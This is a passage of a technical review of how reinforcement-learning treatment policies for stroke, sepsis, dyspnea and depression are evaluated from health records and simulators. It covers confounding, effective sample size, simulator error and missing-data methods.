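The adjusted reward also omits the standard reward's 0.3 penalty for death and 0.1 bonus for a Rankin score of 0 or 1. If one patient in 100 survives with a Rankin score of 5 under the candidate policy instead of dying, the policy gains 0.0047 under the standard reward but only 0.0017 under the adjusted one. This omission alone would cut the policy's lead by almost two-thirds, even without confounding. It can't explain the fall in the one-year results, because neither one-year reward included those terms.

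A third possibility is error in the regressions. The last two rewards in the table differ only in whether Rhee subtracted the predicted risk of early worsening. If that prediction uses only information from admission, the policy's true lead over the clinicians should be the same under both. The estimates were −0.0065 and +0.0025, a difference of 0.0090. Rhee reports that this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.279), but it is almost as large as the gain that needed explaining. Taken at face value, the first estimate would mean the policy was reliably worse than the clinicians.

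A simpler analysis in the study also points to regression error. Rhee estimated the benefit of prescribing a statin at discharge by fitting one outcome model to patients who received a statin and another to those who didn't. Subtracting predicted prognosis cut the estimated benefit by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088, although the patients, treatments and outcomes were the same. The models already adjusted for nearly all the characteristics behind the prediction, so perfect models would have produced the same estimate both times. Only 4,403 patients went without a statin, and a model fitted to so few may adjust poorly for severity. This result also needs checking, because a benefit of 0.0355 is about 0.21 Rankin points, but elsewhere Rhee gives the unadjusted benefit as 0.006 points.

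The prediction may also have included more information than it should have, since Rhee used 743 characteristics to predict prognosis but only 421 to describe the patient's state. If clinicians based treatment on some of the characteristics missing from the state, subtracting the prediction would correct for ordinary confounding. That would be a real improvement, but explaining it would not require a new kind of confounding.

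A more serious concern is that some of the 743 characteristics may date from after treatment. Rhee describes them as baseline information, but the starting set included discharge disability, length of stay and discharge destination. Rhee lists removing these items when preparing the patient's state, but not when building the prognosis model. If they stayed in, the model's prediction would already include any benefit visible by discharge, and subtracting that prediction would erase the benefit. Rhee tested for lost treatment effects by adding artificial ones to simulated outcomes, and found that the adjustment removed about a quarter of them. That test could not detect this problem because the artificial effects did not change patients' condition at discharge.

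The E-value is also less reassuring than it seems. Rhee reports a value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which suggests that only an extremely strong hidden confounder could explain the gain. But the calculation divides the gain by its standard error, so the result mainly reflects statistical precision. Rhee shows that treating the repeated estimates as fully independent raises the value to 302. The usual conversion for a continuous outcome divides by the spread of patients' outcomes instead, which would give an E-value of about 1.2 and mean that a weak confounder could explain the gain.

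The study supports its main practical conclusion that the records show no reliable gain over clinicians, but it doesn't establish that including severity in the reward created a false gain. A cleaner test would keep the policy and the rest of the reward fixed and subtract from the reward a prediction based only on admission data. This would not change the policy's true advantage over clinicians, so any change in the estimated advantage would be evaluation error.

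Rhee turned the experience into a checklist for positive results:

1. Confirm the result with FQE.
2. Check that the ESS is at least 10% of the sample.
3. Calculate an E-value.
4. Remove predicted prognosis from the reward.
5. Compare the result with simpler causal methods.
6. Check whether it is stable across subgroups.

According to Rhee, the AI Clinician and two later policies, one for sepsis and one for coronary artery disease, fail the first check because their developers did not report FQE. Without FQE results, the reported gains are unconfirmed but not refuted, and FQE can also be wrong where overlap is poor. The second and fifth checks are more informative because they can show that an estimate depends on a few patients or on one method. The fourth would be useful in the stricter form described above.

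### Two positive results

A language-model policy for sepsis and a policy for loop diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid from the body) both have positive results. The two studies score survival on different scales, so their gains can be compared only after converting them to mortality.

| Policy and patients | Reward for survival or death | Estimated gain (95% interval) | Approximate fall in mortality | ESS |
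|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, sepsis | +1 or −1 | 0.214 (0.091 to 0.300) | 11 percentage points | 1.9 of 500 |
| Loop diuretics, all test patients | +100 or −100 | 1.03 (−0.05 to 2.10) | 0.5 percentage points | 3,168 of 6,805 |
| Loop diuretics, stays that included a state where the policy breaks with usual practice | +100 or −100 | 3.17 (0.77 to 5.46) | 1.6 percentage points | 550 of 2,152 |

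The largest reported gain has by far the weakest overlap. In the evaluation by Pei and colleagues, one patient has two-thirds of the total weight. The limit of 20 on each ratio of treatment probabilities applied to 47% of decisions. Removing this limit barely changed the estimate, but the result would still depend almost entirely on one or two patients.

Pei and colleagues also evaluated a network trained only to imitate clinicians. It should score about as well as the clinicians, who had a doubly robust value of 0.667, but it scored −0.481, with an interval from −0.819 to 0.896. Random dosing scored −1.498, although the lowest possible value is −1. We can't rely on an estimator with errors this large to measure a gain of 0.214.

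FQE's estimates were more plausible, with similar values for the imitation policy (0.583) and the clinicians (0.567). Its estimate for the language-model policy was 0.685, which is 0.118 above the clinicians. But the clinicians' actual discounted average in these records was about 0.65, so FQE underestimated the only policy with a known result by roughly 0.08. If it underestimated the language-model policy by less, much of that policy's lead could be error. The gain also doesn't seem to come from the language model itself. When Pei and colleagues applied the same selection step to a numerical imitation model, the doubly robust estimate was 0.880, compared with 0.881 for the language model.

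The researchers also tested the approach on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, after refitting everything except the language model. To maintain overlap, they blended each policy with the clinicians' own choices. The lead shrank to 0.058 (interval −0.043 to 0.172). Random dosing, blended the same way, had the same estimated value as the clinicians' choices, 0.330. The blending may therefore have left this test unable to tell good policies from bad ones.

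The objections about overlap apply much less to *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. The study covers 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital by patients who needed extra oxygen, and one daily decision, whether to give a loop diuretic. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 60 states. In 36, where the choice seemed to make little difference, the policy leaves the decision to the doctors. In 22 it recommends what most doctors already did, and in only two does it recommend the less common choice, which in both cases is to give the drug. Without the option of deferring to doctors, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10%.

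The researchers chose the policy using stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on stays from 2019, which largely avoids the bias from reporting the best of many candidates. Three other estimators also showed improvements. The result for all test patients is still uncertain. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7% (p = 0.03), but the researchers used a one-sided test, and the 95% interval for the fall (−0.03 to 1.05 percentage points) includes zero.

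Nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two unusual states. Mortality in that group falls from 3.8% to 2.2%, and this drop of 1.6 percentage points equals about 34 fewer deaths. The drop of 0.5 points across all 6,805 stays equals about 35. The larger percentage drop in the smaller group is therefore not separate evidence of a benefit.

The estimated effect is large. In the two states, the policy would add about 1,900 patient-days of diuretic treatment to the 1,000 or so that doctors gave. If those extra days accounted for the benefit, they would prevent 34 of about 82 deaths, or one for every 56 extra days of treatment. The patients were older than average, with signs of excess fluid and mild kidney impairment. Doctors may have withheld the drug from those who looked too frail, and such patients would have been more likely to die anyway.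 The researchers reduced 243 recorded features to 60 states, so patients in the same state could still differ in ways their doctors noticed.

The smaller group is also hard to define in advance. Patients belong to it only if they reach one of the two states during their stay, and earlier treatment can affect whether they do, so the group would be somewhat different under the new policy. A hospital therefore couldn't expect the 1.6-point fall in a group it had identified at admission. But it could run a trial that randomises patients when they enter either state. Doctors gave the drug on about a third of patients' days in those states, so giving it and withholding it are both already part of normal care.

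## What can simulated patients show?

Before trying a policy on real patients, researchers can test it on simulated ones, as Bennett and Hauser did for depression. A simulator is a model that generates outcomes for treatments patients didn't receive, including treatments clinicians never gave, so the sample doesn't shrink when the policy and clinicians rarely choose the same treatment. But researchers can check only some of the simulated outcomes against real ones.

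### Running a policy step by step

To build a simulator from records, researchers estimate how likely each next state is, given the patient's current state and treatment. With only a few states, they can count. If 200 patients with low blood pressure received fluid and 160 of them had normal pressure four hours later, the simulator gives the next such patient an 80% chance of normal pressure. With dozens of measurements, they train a regression or a neural network to make the same kind of prediction. A policy then runs through the simulator like this:

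1. Start with a real patient's first recorded state.
2. Let the policy choose a treatment.
3. Draw the patient's next state at random, using the simulator's probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the patient dies, leaves hospital or reaches the end of the study period, then add up the rewards.
5. Do the same for many patients and average the results.

In the invented sepsis example with decisions at noon and four o'clock, fitted Q evaluation gave a survival rate of 86%. A simulator with the same probabilities would give the same answer, apart from chance error. That error is about 3 percentage points either way with 500 simulated patients and 0.3 points with 50,000, but adding patients does not correct a wrong probability in the simulator.

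### Simulators from physiology and from records

Some simulators are built from medical knowledge. *DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) brings together four of them. Two use differential equations to model how tumour cells grow and respond to treatment, one for chemotherapy alone and the other for chemotherapy with radiotherapy. The third uses equations for glucose and insulin in type 1 diabetes, with parameters from data on 300 people. The fourth, for sepsis, is a set of rules that its developers wrote from experience. For example, at each step antibiotics have a 50% chance of bringing a high heart rate down to normal, and a patient dies if at least three of four vital signs are abnormal.

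Other simulators are built from patient records, including Bennett and Hauser's. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built another from intensive-care data to test learning algorithms.

In a physiological simulator, a drug's effect comes from an equation, so doctors' reasons for prescribing it can't distort the result. The equation may still be wrong for people; the model of combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy, for example, takes some of its parameters from mice. A simulator learned from records describes the patients a hospital treats, but it reproduces confounding by indication. If doctors gave vasopressors mainly to the sickest patients, simulated patients may die more often because they receive vasopressors. Luo, Zhu and colleagues add that neural-network simulators can be inaccurate for patients and treatments that are rare in the data.

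### How small errors grow, and how policies exploit them

Suppose the true risk of death is 1% in each four-hour block of a hospital stay, and a simulator estimates it as 1.5%. Few people would notice the difference over one block, but over 13 blocks true mortality is 12.2% and simulated mortality is 17.8%. That 5.6-percentage-point error is larger than the fall in mortality that Tan and colleagues estimated for their tube-feeding policy.

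Errors can also compound. If a simulator slightly overstates how much fluid raises blood pressure, the patient's next state is too healthy, and the following prediction starts from that error. After several steps, the simulated patient may have a combination of readings and treatments that no real patient had.

A simulator's errors cancel out in a comparison only if they are the same size for every policy. Optimisation makes that unlikely, because the algorithm searches for the treatments with the best simulated results, and some of those look best only because the simulator is wrong about them. Suppose 80% of patients survive whatever dose of a drug they get, but only six patients in the records received the highest dose, and all six survived. There is a 26% chance of all six surviving, so this will happen with some rarely used doses. The simulator then predicts 100% survival at the highest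 dose, the algorithm prescribes it to everyone, and a test in the same simulator shows everyone surviving.

A second simulator, fitted to different patients, would probably expose this error. But it wouldn't help if the doctors treating both groups had reserved the highest dose for patients who already looked likely to recover, because both simulators would then be wrong in the same direction.

### What happens after treatment stops?

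Bennett and Hauser had no scores from patients who had stopped treatment, so they assumed that these patients' scores stay the same on average, an assumption they call a "coarse approximation". They left the natural course of untreated illness to future work, noting that data on it are hard to collect for ethical and other reasons.

The assumption matters because the AI policy looks at a patient's scores to decide when to stop. In a toy version of the clinic, treatment does nothing. At each session, a patient's score is either 4 points above or 4 points below where she started, with equal chances, and one week's score has no bearing on the next. The rule is to stop at the first +4, or after two sessions at the latest. The four possible courses are equally likely:

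| Score at session 1 | Score at session 2 | Result under the stopping rule | Result if always treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +4 | +4 after 1 session | +4 after 2 sessions |
| +4 | −4 | +4 after 1 session | −4 after 2 sessions |
| −4 | +4 | +4 after 2 sessions | +4 after 2 sessions |
| −4 | −4 | −4 after 2 sessions | −4 after 2 sessions |
| Average | | +2 after 1.5 sessions | 0 after 2 sessions |

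The stopping rule appears to gain an average of 2 points in 1.5 sessions, while always treating gains nothing in 2. The difference in points comes entirely from patients who score +4 and then −4. The rule ended their treatment after one good week, and they were assumed to stay at +4. But they would have been at −4 a week later, treated or not, so both policies would have averaged zero.

This happens only if the swings are temporary. If each change were permanent and added to the last, the four results under the rule would be +4, +4, 0 and −8, which average zero. Measurement error makes at least some of the movement in real scores temporary.

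Fitting the simulator to records would not remove the problem. In the toy clinic, patients who score +4 and continue treatment lose an average of 4 points by the next session. A transition model that uses patients' history would learn that loss and apply it to anyone who continues. Anyone who stops would lose nothing, so stopping after a good week would look like the right decision.

Something similar could explain why the AI policy in the 2013 study produced more improvement from half as many sessions. If one transition model generated all the scores, stopping early can raise average improvement only if the patients who stop would have got worse by continuing. More sessions might have harmed them, or the policy might have stopped treatment when their scores were temporarily good. Bennett and Hauser can't exclude the second explanation without scores from people who have left treatment, but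 nobody has shown that it is the right one. The simulation could also understate what early stopping achieves, because some people with depression keep improving after treatment ends.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Simulators are more reliable for testing methods than for testing treatments. In a simulation, researchers can run any policy and observe its true value, then check whether a learning algorithm found a good policy and whether an evaluation method scored it correctly.

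Luo, Zhu and colleagues trained up to 12 algorithms in each of their four simulators, first with the original settings and then with patients whose responses to drugs varied, before adding noisy measurements and finally missing ones. In the diabetes simulator, the algorithms' scores ranged from −304 to 124 with the original settings. Once patients varied, the best score was −145, not far above the −183 of the best simple policy (random doses, no drug or the maximum dose). In the chemotherapy simulator, the best score fell from 371 to 170. But several algorithms did better with varied patients in the simulator that combines chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

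The sepsis results show that an average score can hide what happened to patients. A patient scores +1 for discharge, −1 for death and 0 for anything else. When measurements were missing, the top algorithm averaged −0.05, compared with −0.82 for the best simple policy. If its reported standard deviation of 0.27 describes individual patients, more than 90% of them were still alive in hospital when the simulation ended.

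Simulators can also reveal dangerous mistakes before anyone is harmed. In a 2025 thesis, *Dynamic treatment regime for electronic health record*, Luo reports that language models given clinical knowledge sometimes matched or beat reinforcement learning in simulated diabetes care, but also mixed up units and chose unsafe doses.

DTR-Bench has no usual-care comparator, and its algorithms learn by experimenting on virtual patients, so its results don't show whether off-policy evaluation works. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) includes a usual-care comparator and tests off-policy evaluation. It simulates eight invented diseases, each with 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and 8 symptoms. A treatment that cures patients in one state may do nothing in another, and the policy receives only the symptoms as input. For each disease, the algorithms learned from 131,072 simulated patients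 in a randomised trial that was more likely to assign treatments with better average results.

The researchers simulated usual care with a policy that is given each treatment's average effectiveness. The policy becomes less likely to repeat a treatment that has just failed, and it avoids treatments that could worsen a severe symptom. It cannot identify the hidden states. The table shows averages across the eight diseases, on a scale where 100 is the highest possible score. The last column shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in estimating a policy's score from trial records.

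| Policy | True score | Patients reaching remission | Adverse events per 10,000 patients | Error of weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −0.1 | 47% | 55 | not reported |
| Imitation of the trial's choices | 18.5 | 59% | 45 | 2.3 |
| Usual-care rule | 39.3 | 72% | 31 | not reported |
| TD3+BC (part learning, part imitation) | 52.3 | 80% | 31 | 36.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 72.5 | 91% | 22 | 35.0 |
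| Deep Q-network | 75.2 | 94% | 25 | 10.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.0 | 95% | 20 | 10.7 |

Two further learning algorithms scored 2.4 and 17.1, so four of the six beat the usual-care rule. The test favoured the algorithms, because the rule can't recognise subtypes of a disease, as real clinicians often can. Hargrave and colleagues also seem to have chosen how long to train each algorithm by checking its performance in the simulator, which nobody can do with real patients. The best setting for conservative Q-learning gave later rewards no weight, so EpiCare is a weak test of planning ahead.

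With less data, the algorithms lost their lead over the usual-care rule. The first to overtake it needed 2,048 patients, while trials of this design typically have hundreds and the largest had 2,876. Performance also depended on where the data came from. In one of the diseases, a deep Q-network scored 77 when trained on the randomised trial but −60 when trained on patients treated under the usual-care rule. Of the algorithms trained on those patients, only two did better than the rule. Hospital records are closer to the usual-care data, since clinicians rarely choose treatments at random.

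Off-policy evaluation did poorly even without hidden confounding and with data from another 131,072 patients. Weighted importance sampling was accurate for the policy that imitated the trial, but its typical error for TD3+BC was almost three times TD3+BC's true lead over usual care. A simple regression method was off by 106 points for conservative Q-learning. These errors in estimated scores don't directly measure ranking, but the true scores of the top three policies lie within 6 points of each other, so errors of 11 to 35 points could easily put them in the wrong order. Hargrave and colleagues did not test fitted Q evaluation, which ranked policies best in Tang and Wiens's simulator.

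A method that fails with over 100,000 randomised patients is unlikely to work on hospital records, but one that succeeds may still fail there. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for harder tests that go beyond fixed time steps and population averages, and provides simulators in which the timing of treatment can vary.

### A digital twin for sepsis

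In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a simulator learned from patient records both to choose sepsis treatments and to evaluate them. They call it a digital twin, meaning that it simulates an individual patient's course. They trained it on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients from eight hospitals, which they converted into sequences of codes for measurements, drugs and each four-hour step in time. Like a language model, it predicts the next code from the previous ones.

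To simulate a treatment, the program inserts the drug's code and runs the model forward for 24 simulated hours. It compares vasopressors, antibiotics, steroids and none of these, then picks the option with the best predicted outcome. It repeats the process when new data arrive.

The model's first guess was right for 55% of drug codes but only 27% of codes for laboratory results, vital signs and orders. Some misses are harmless, such as putting two readings in the wrong order. But the model can use only the latest 512 codes, and a simulated day probably runs to thousands, so information from the start of the day may drop out of its input before the day ends.

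The model's responses to drugs are a more serious problem. Pickard and colleagues inserted between 1 and 20 steroid codes into the records of severely ill patients, and predicted mortality fell from 38% to 12%. The benefit of steroids in sepsis is still disputed after more than 60 randomised trials, so an effect that large is hard to believe. With vasopressors, predicted mortality rose from 49% at one code to 73% at ten, then fell to 52% at twenty. Confounding by indication could explain the rise.

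The researchers evaluated the planner on patient records and in a simulator. With weighted importance sampling on the records, the planner and a reinforcement learning policy scored about the same, and both scored higher than the clinicians. In the simulator, the planner consistently beat the reinforcement learning policy. Pickard and colleagues treat consistency between the two evaluations as stronger evidence than either alone, but the planner's advantage over the reinforcement learning policy appears only in the simulator, which is the same model it uses for planning.

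The record-based estimate doesn't quite describe the planner either, because Pickard and colleagues evaluated a softened version that favours options with better predicted scores but sometimes picks others. If those scores are risks of death, the softened policy would choose an option with a 30% risk only 1.2 times as often as one with a 40% risk. It would be easier to evaluate than the planner but behave very differently.

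To test whether the planner was exploiting errors in its own model, the researchers had it plan with a version of the model saved 40% of the way through training, then scored the results with a later version. The planner still did better than the clinicians. The researchers conclude that this rules out exploitation of a shared model, which is too strong because both versions learned from the same confounded records. If both overestimate the benefit of steroids, a policy that gives more steroids will score better under either one. When its goal is to reduce deaths, the planner recommends more steroids than clinicians gave. Pickard and colleagues note that this fits trial evidence of a probable benefit, which supports the direction of the advice but not the size of the predicted effect.

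### Checking a simulator

The model used to evaluate a policy should share as little as possible with the model used to learn it. For the sepsis planner, researchers could evaluate with a different type of model fitted to patients from other hospitals. That would catch many chance errors, but not confounding that occurs at all the hospitals.

A simulator should also reproduce the outcomes of usual care, but this is a weak test, including when Bennett and Hauser compared their results with Centerstone's averages. A match doesn't validate predictions for a new policy, which leads to courses of treatment that the clinicians seldom or never chose. In the toy clinic, the simulator would exactly match the results of always treating, but its prediction for the stopping rule would still be off by 2 points.

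Predicting what happens after treatment changes is a harder test. Researchers can fit a simulator to records from before a new guideline, a drug shortage or a cap on paid sessions, then compare its predictions with what happened afterwards. They need to watch for other changes at the same time, such as a different mix of patients. They can also simulate a completed trial. With the digital twin, they could give steroids to a random half of the virtual patients and compare the difference in mortality with that in the real steroid trial.

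When no data can test an assumption, researchers can vary it until the conclusion changes. In the 2013 study, 91% of simulated patients stopped before the eighth session under the $189 policy. If they lost an average of 0.95 points after stopping, the policy's lead of 0.86 points over always treating would disappear. The AI policy would remain more efficient until patients who stopped early lost about 3.5 points each, because it took 0.7 sessions per point of improvement and always treating took 1.7. A clinic could measure the actual loss by sending patients the same four questions a few months after their last session.

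## How do missing data change the comparison?

Even if a clinic sent every former patient the four questions, some wouldn't reply, and those who had got worse might be the least likely to. Records from ordinary care have similar gaps. These gaps distort a policy's estimated value when the missing results differ from the recorded ones, and they distort its estimated advantage over usual care when they affect one policy's estimate more than the other's.

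### Four kinds of gap

The most familiar kind of missing data is a measurement that nobody took. Centerstone's clinicians didn't collect the depression score at every session, and patients could skip it. For their pilot analysis, Bennett and colleagues kept only patients with a score at the start, another at the third visit and a final one between the fifth and tenth. Their finding that 52.8% of patients reliably improved therefore excludes everyone who quit before the fifth visit.

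Records can also lack treatment data. Rhee started with 129,033 stroke admissions and dropped about 12,800 that had no data on treatment in the acute phase or at discharge. Reading a blank as "no treatment" can be worse than dropping the record. In the 200-patient hospital, 50% of the 80 severe patients who took the drug recovered, against 30% of the 20 who didn't. If the hospital lost the drug orders for 20 of the treated patients, 10 of whom recovered, and those patients were counted as untreated, the untreated group would appear to have 16 recoveries among 40 patients, or 40%. The drug's apparent benefit would fall from 20 percentage points to 10.

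Health records sometimes lack a patient's final outcome. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* (2019) compares the deaths in a lung cancer database built from health records with those in a national death index. Of the patients whose deaths the database had missed, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying, and 74% within four months. An analyst who assumes that these patients survived as long as others still under observation will overestimate survival. In one treatment group, the missing deaths raised estimated median survival by about half a month. In a simulated database that captured only 63.4% of deaths, the overestimate was 3.3 months.

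Care received elsewhere is hard to spot. Wang's 2023 thesis, *Statistical Methods for Missing Data and Composite Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning*, lists switching between healthcare systems among the common causes of missing data. In the first hospital's records, a patient readmitted to a second hospital may look like one who stayed well. A policy that discharges patients sooner could then seem better because more of their complications and treatment costs occur elsewhere.

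### Why is the value missing?

Statisticians classify missing values by what makes them missing. For the depression score, the three types might look like this:

- **Missing completely at random:** the clinic's tablet fails one morning, so nobody can answer. The gap has nothing to do with the patients.
- **Missing at random:** younger patients skip the questions more often, but among patients of the same age, those who skip are doing as well as those who answer. Recorded information fully explains the pattern.
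- **Missing not at random:** patients skip the questions because they feel worse that day. The chance of a gap depends on the missing score itself, even among patients whose records look the same.

Wang notes that the first type is rare in practice, and that nobody can distinguish the second from the third using the data alone. Telling them apart would require knowing the missing values.

In the stroke registry, about 4,900 patients had no disability score at three months, so Rhee excluded them. Their strokes were more severe on arrival, averaging 6.8 on the NIH Stroke Scale (NIHSS), where higher is worse, compared with 4.0 for the patients who stayed in the study. This difference shows that the scores were not missing completely at random. Rhee takes it as a sign of mild bias from values missing not at random. But severity is in the records, so the scores could still be missing at random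 if equally severe patients had the same outcomes with and without follow-up.

### Ordering a test is information

Doctors order many tests because they are worried about a patient, so an order can indicate the patient's condition before the result comes back. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals take routine blood samples in the early morning, while patients with worrying symptoms may have tests at other hours. The time of an order predicts death, sometimes better than the test result does.

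Sicker patients have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of a standard health rating, meaning they had life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. A study that accepts only patients with plenty of data will tend to select sicker ones.

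Introducing an AI policy can change what a test order indicates about a patient's risk. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are deteriorating, and doctors order a lactate test for 16 of those 20 and for 8 of the other 80. Two-thirds of the tested patients are deteriorating, compared with 5% of the untested ones, so a policy trained on these records might treat any tested patient as high-risk. If the hospital then introduces the AI and tests everyone to get complete data, only 20% of tested patients will be deteriorating, and the policy will overtreat. Evaluating the policy on the old records can't reveal this problem, because doctors ordered all of those tests under the old pattern.

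One response is to let the policy choose the tests as well as the treatments, as *Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Active Feature Acquisition* (2020) does for sepsis. The researchers had to fill in the measurements their policy didn't request. They found this very challenging because the policy that produced the data had requested different ones.

A policy can also respond directly to missing data. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, evaluated a sepsis policy that lowers both drug doses by one level whenever the previous outcome is missing. As they raised the share of missing outcomes from 20% to 80%, the policy's estimated value fell from 2.94 to 2.32, even when the evaluation could use every outcome. The value probably fell because the policy cut doses more often.

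### How the depression study handled missing scores

In about 30% of Centerstone's data, clinicians made a treatment decision without a current score. Bennett and Hauser therefore had their program keep a probability for each state the patient might be in, known as a belief state. Before each session, the program predicts the new probabilities from the old ones:

b′(s′) = sum over all states s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

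Here b(s) is the current probability of state s, a is the treatment decision and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving from s to s′. When a score o arrives, the program updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

b(s | o) = P(o | s) × b(s) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the score is missing, the program keeps the predicted probabilities as they are.

Take an invented patient who has definitely improved by session 2. Suppose improved patients have an 80% chance of still being improved a session later, and other patients have a 30% chance of becoming so. The program predicts an 80% chance that she is improved at session 3. Her score is missing, so the figure stays at 80%. For session 4 it predicts 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. She then reports a good score, which 90% of improved patients would do and 20% of the others. The probability rises to

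(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.63/0.69 ≈ 91%

Leaving the probability of improvement at 80% at session 3 was correct only if improved patients skip the questions as often as other patients do. If instead 20% of improved patients skip them and 50% of the others do, a missing score is evidence against improvement, and the probability should have dropped to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.10), or about 62%.

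With no scores missing, the AI policy's cost per point fell from $189.93 to $181.72, and its average improvement rose from 5.59 points to 6.07. This comparison measures how much worse the policy performs when it has less information. It doesn't test whether real patients skipped questions for reasons related to their condition. Both runs simulated patients using transition probabilities based on the scores real patients had provided. If people tended to skip questions when they felt worse, those probabilities would be too optimistic and both results would look too good.

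Even the effect of losing information is hard to measure from these results. The rule that stops after three sessions never uses a score, yet its average improvement fell from 3.22 to 2.56 points, a larger drop than the AI's 0.48. Chance could explain both drops. If each run used 500 independent patients, the 95% interval for the AI's drop is about −0.3 to 1.3 points.

### Four common methods

| Method | What it assumes | How it enters off-policy evaluation |
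|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | Nothing has changed since the last reading | An old value fills the gap in the patient's state or outcome |
| Multiple imputation | Recorded data explain the gaps, and the model that fills them is right | Analysts repeat the whole evaluation on several filled-in copies of the records |
| Missingness indicators | Doctors will keep ordering tests for the same reasons | "Measured or not" becomes part of the state, for both the model of clinicians' choices and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) |
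| Censoring weights | Every kind of patient has some chance of remaining under observation, and analysts can estimate it | Each observed step counts more if similar steps often go unobserved |

According to *Missingness as Stability* (2019), studies of reinforcement learning for healthcare commonly carry the last value forward when a measurement is missing, and few also use the information in the pattern of gaps. Carrying values forward can hide a treatment's effect. If a vasopressor raises a patient's blood pressure but nobody measures it in the next four hours, FQE will learn from a record that shows no change in blood pressure.

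Multiple imputation fills each gap with several plausible values, so that the uncertainty about them carries through to the result. With m filled-in copies, the variance of the average estimate is

W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average variance within a copy and B is the variance between the copies' estimates. Suppose five copies give recovery rates of 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%, each with a standard error of 3 points. The total variance is 9 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 12, so the standard error rises to about 3.5 points.

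If a policy relies on filled-in values at the bedside, the method of filling them in is part of the policy. Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025), in *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL*, note that when a program learns while it acts, its early guesses at missing values also affect what data it collects later. They kept several sets of guesses in parallel and found preliminary evidence that this could help in a simple grid-world task.

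Missingness indicators let a model use the fact that a doctor ordered a test. This can reduce unmeasured confounding, because the order can partly reflect a concern that nobody wrote down. The indicators can be combined with imputation. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* filled in missing results for 39 laboratory tests, then checked how much of its model's predictive power came from the pattern of testing. The same check would be useful for a treatment policy, since a policy that depends heavily on the testing pattern may fail when testing changes.

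### Do the corrections work?

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines a set of sepsis records in which about 72% of patients didn't have a complete record for the study period, mostly because they left intensive care early. The paper proves that an evaluation by regression can ignore such gaps if the data are missing at random. The regression compares patients in the same state who received the same treatment, so it isn't biased when some states have more gaps than others, whereas a simple average over patients with complete records can be.

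If the data are missing not at random, the regression is biased too, and adding patients doesn't remove the bias. In a simulation, 95% intervals calculated without accounting for this contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 patients and 82% with 1,000, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

Wang, Xu and colleagues correct the bias by dividing each observed step's contribution by the probability of observing it. Because that probability depends on outcomes that may be missing, they need a shadow variable, a recorded measurement that is related to the outcome but, given the outcome's value, doesn't help predict whether that value is missing. For sepsis, they chose the patient's previous consciousness score.

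The researchers tested the method on 4,490 complete sepsis records, from which they removed later steps using a known rule that made healthier patients more likely to leave early. The table shows their estimates for a fitted model of the clinicians and for one of three learned policies, a deep Q-network. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | Complete data | Gaps ignored | Censoring weights |
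|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Learned policy | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Learned policy's lead | 1.09 | 0.93 | 1.24 |

Weighting brought both values close to the complete-data results, but it estimated the difference between them no better than ignoring the missing data did. Ignoring the missing data made both policies look worse by similar amounts, so most of the error cancelled out in the difference. The other two learned policies show the same pattern. The individual values have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence against weighting, but it does show that a large bias in each value can leave the comparison almost unchanged.

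Wei and colleagues ran a harsher test on the records of 13,943 sepsis patients, in which they made low rewards much more likely to be missing. The reward was the fall in a patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure on a scale from 0 to 24.

| How the evaluation handles missing rewards | Estimated value, 20% missing | Estimated value, 80% missing |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards known | 2.94 | 2.32 |
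| Recover rewards from the next state | 2.99 | 4.98 |
| Censoring weights | 4.15 | 11.91 |
| Ignore steps without a reward | 4.54 | 11.76 |
| Fill in with a regression | 6.22 | 20.02 |

With 80% of rewards missing, the regression implied that SOFA scores would fall by an average of 20 points, which is possible only for patients who start at 20 or higher. This happened because the regression was fitted to the better results and then applied to the missing ones as if they were similar.

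Wei and colleagues' own method did best. From steps with a recorded reward, it learns a function of the patient's state, treatment and next state that equals the true reward on average, then uses that function to fill in the missing rewards. But the recorded state appears to include the SOFA score, so the missing reward could be calculated by subtracting one state's score from the next. Few missing outcomes in real records would be that easy to recover. The researchers also assumed that doctors may order fewer laboratory tests for deteriorating patients, whereas Rusanov and colleagues found more testing in sicker patients. If the missing results were the good ones, ignoring the gaps would make the policy look worse instead of better.

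### When zero stands for "unknown"

Filling gaps with a fixed number can be worse than any of these methods. Rhee's standard reward included an early component based on the change in a patient's NIHSS score over the first 24 hours. The 24-hour score was missing in about 80% of records, and Rhee used zero instead. It isn't clear whether the zero replaced the reward or the score. If it replaced the reward, the patient would presumably count as unchanged. If it replaced the score, the average patient, who arrived with a score of 4.0, would seem to have recovered completely in a day, because a score of zero means no measurable symptoms.

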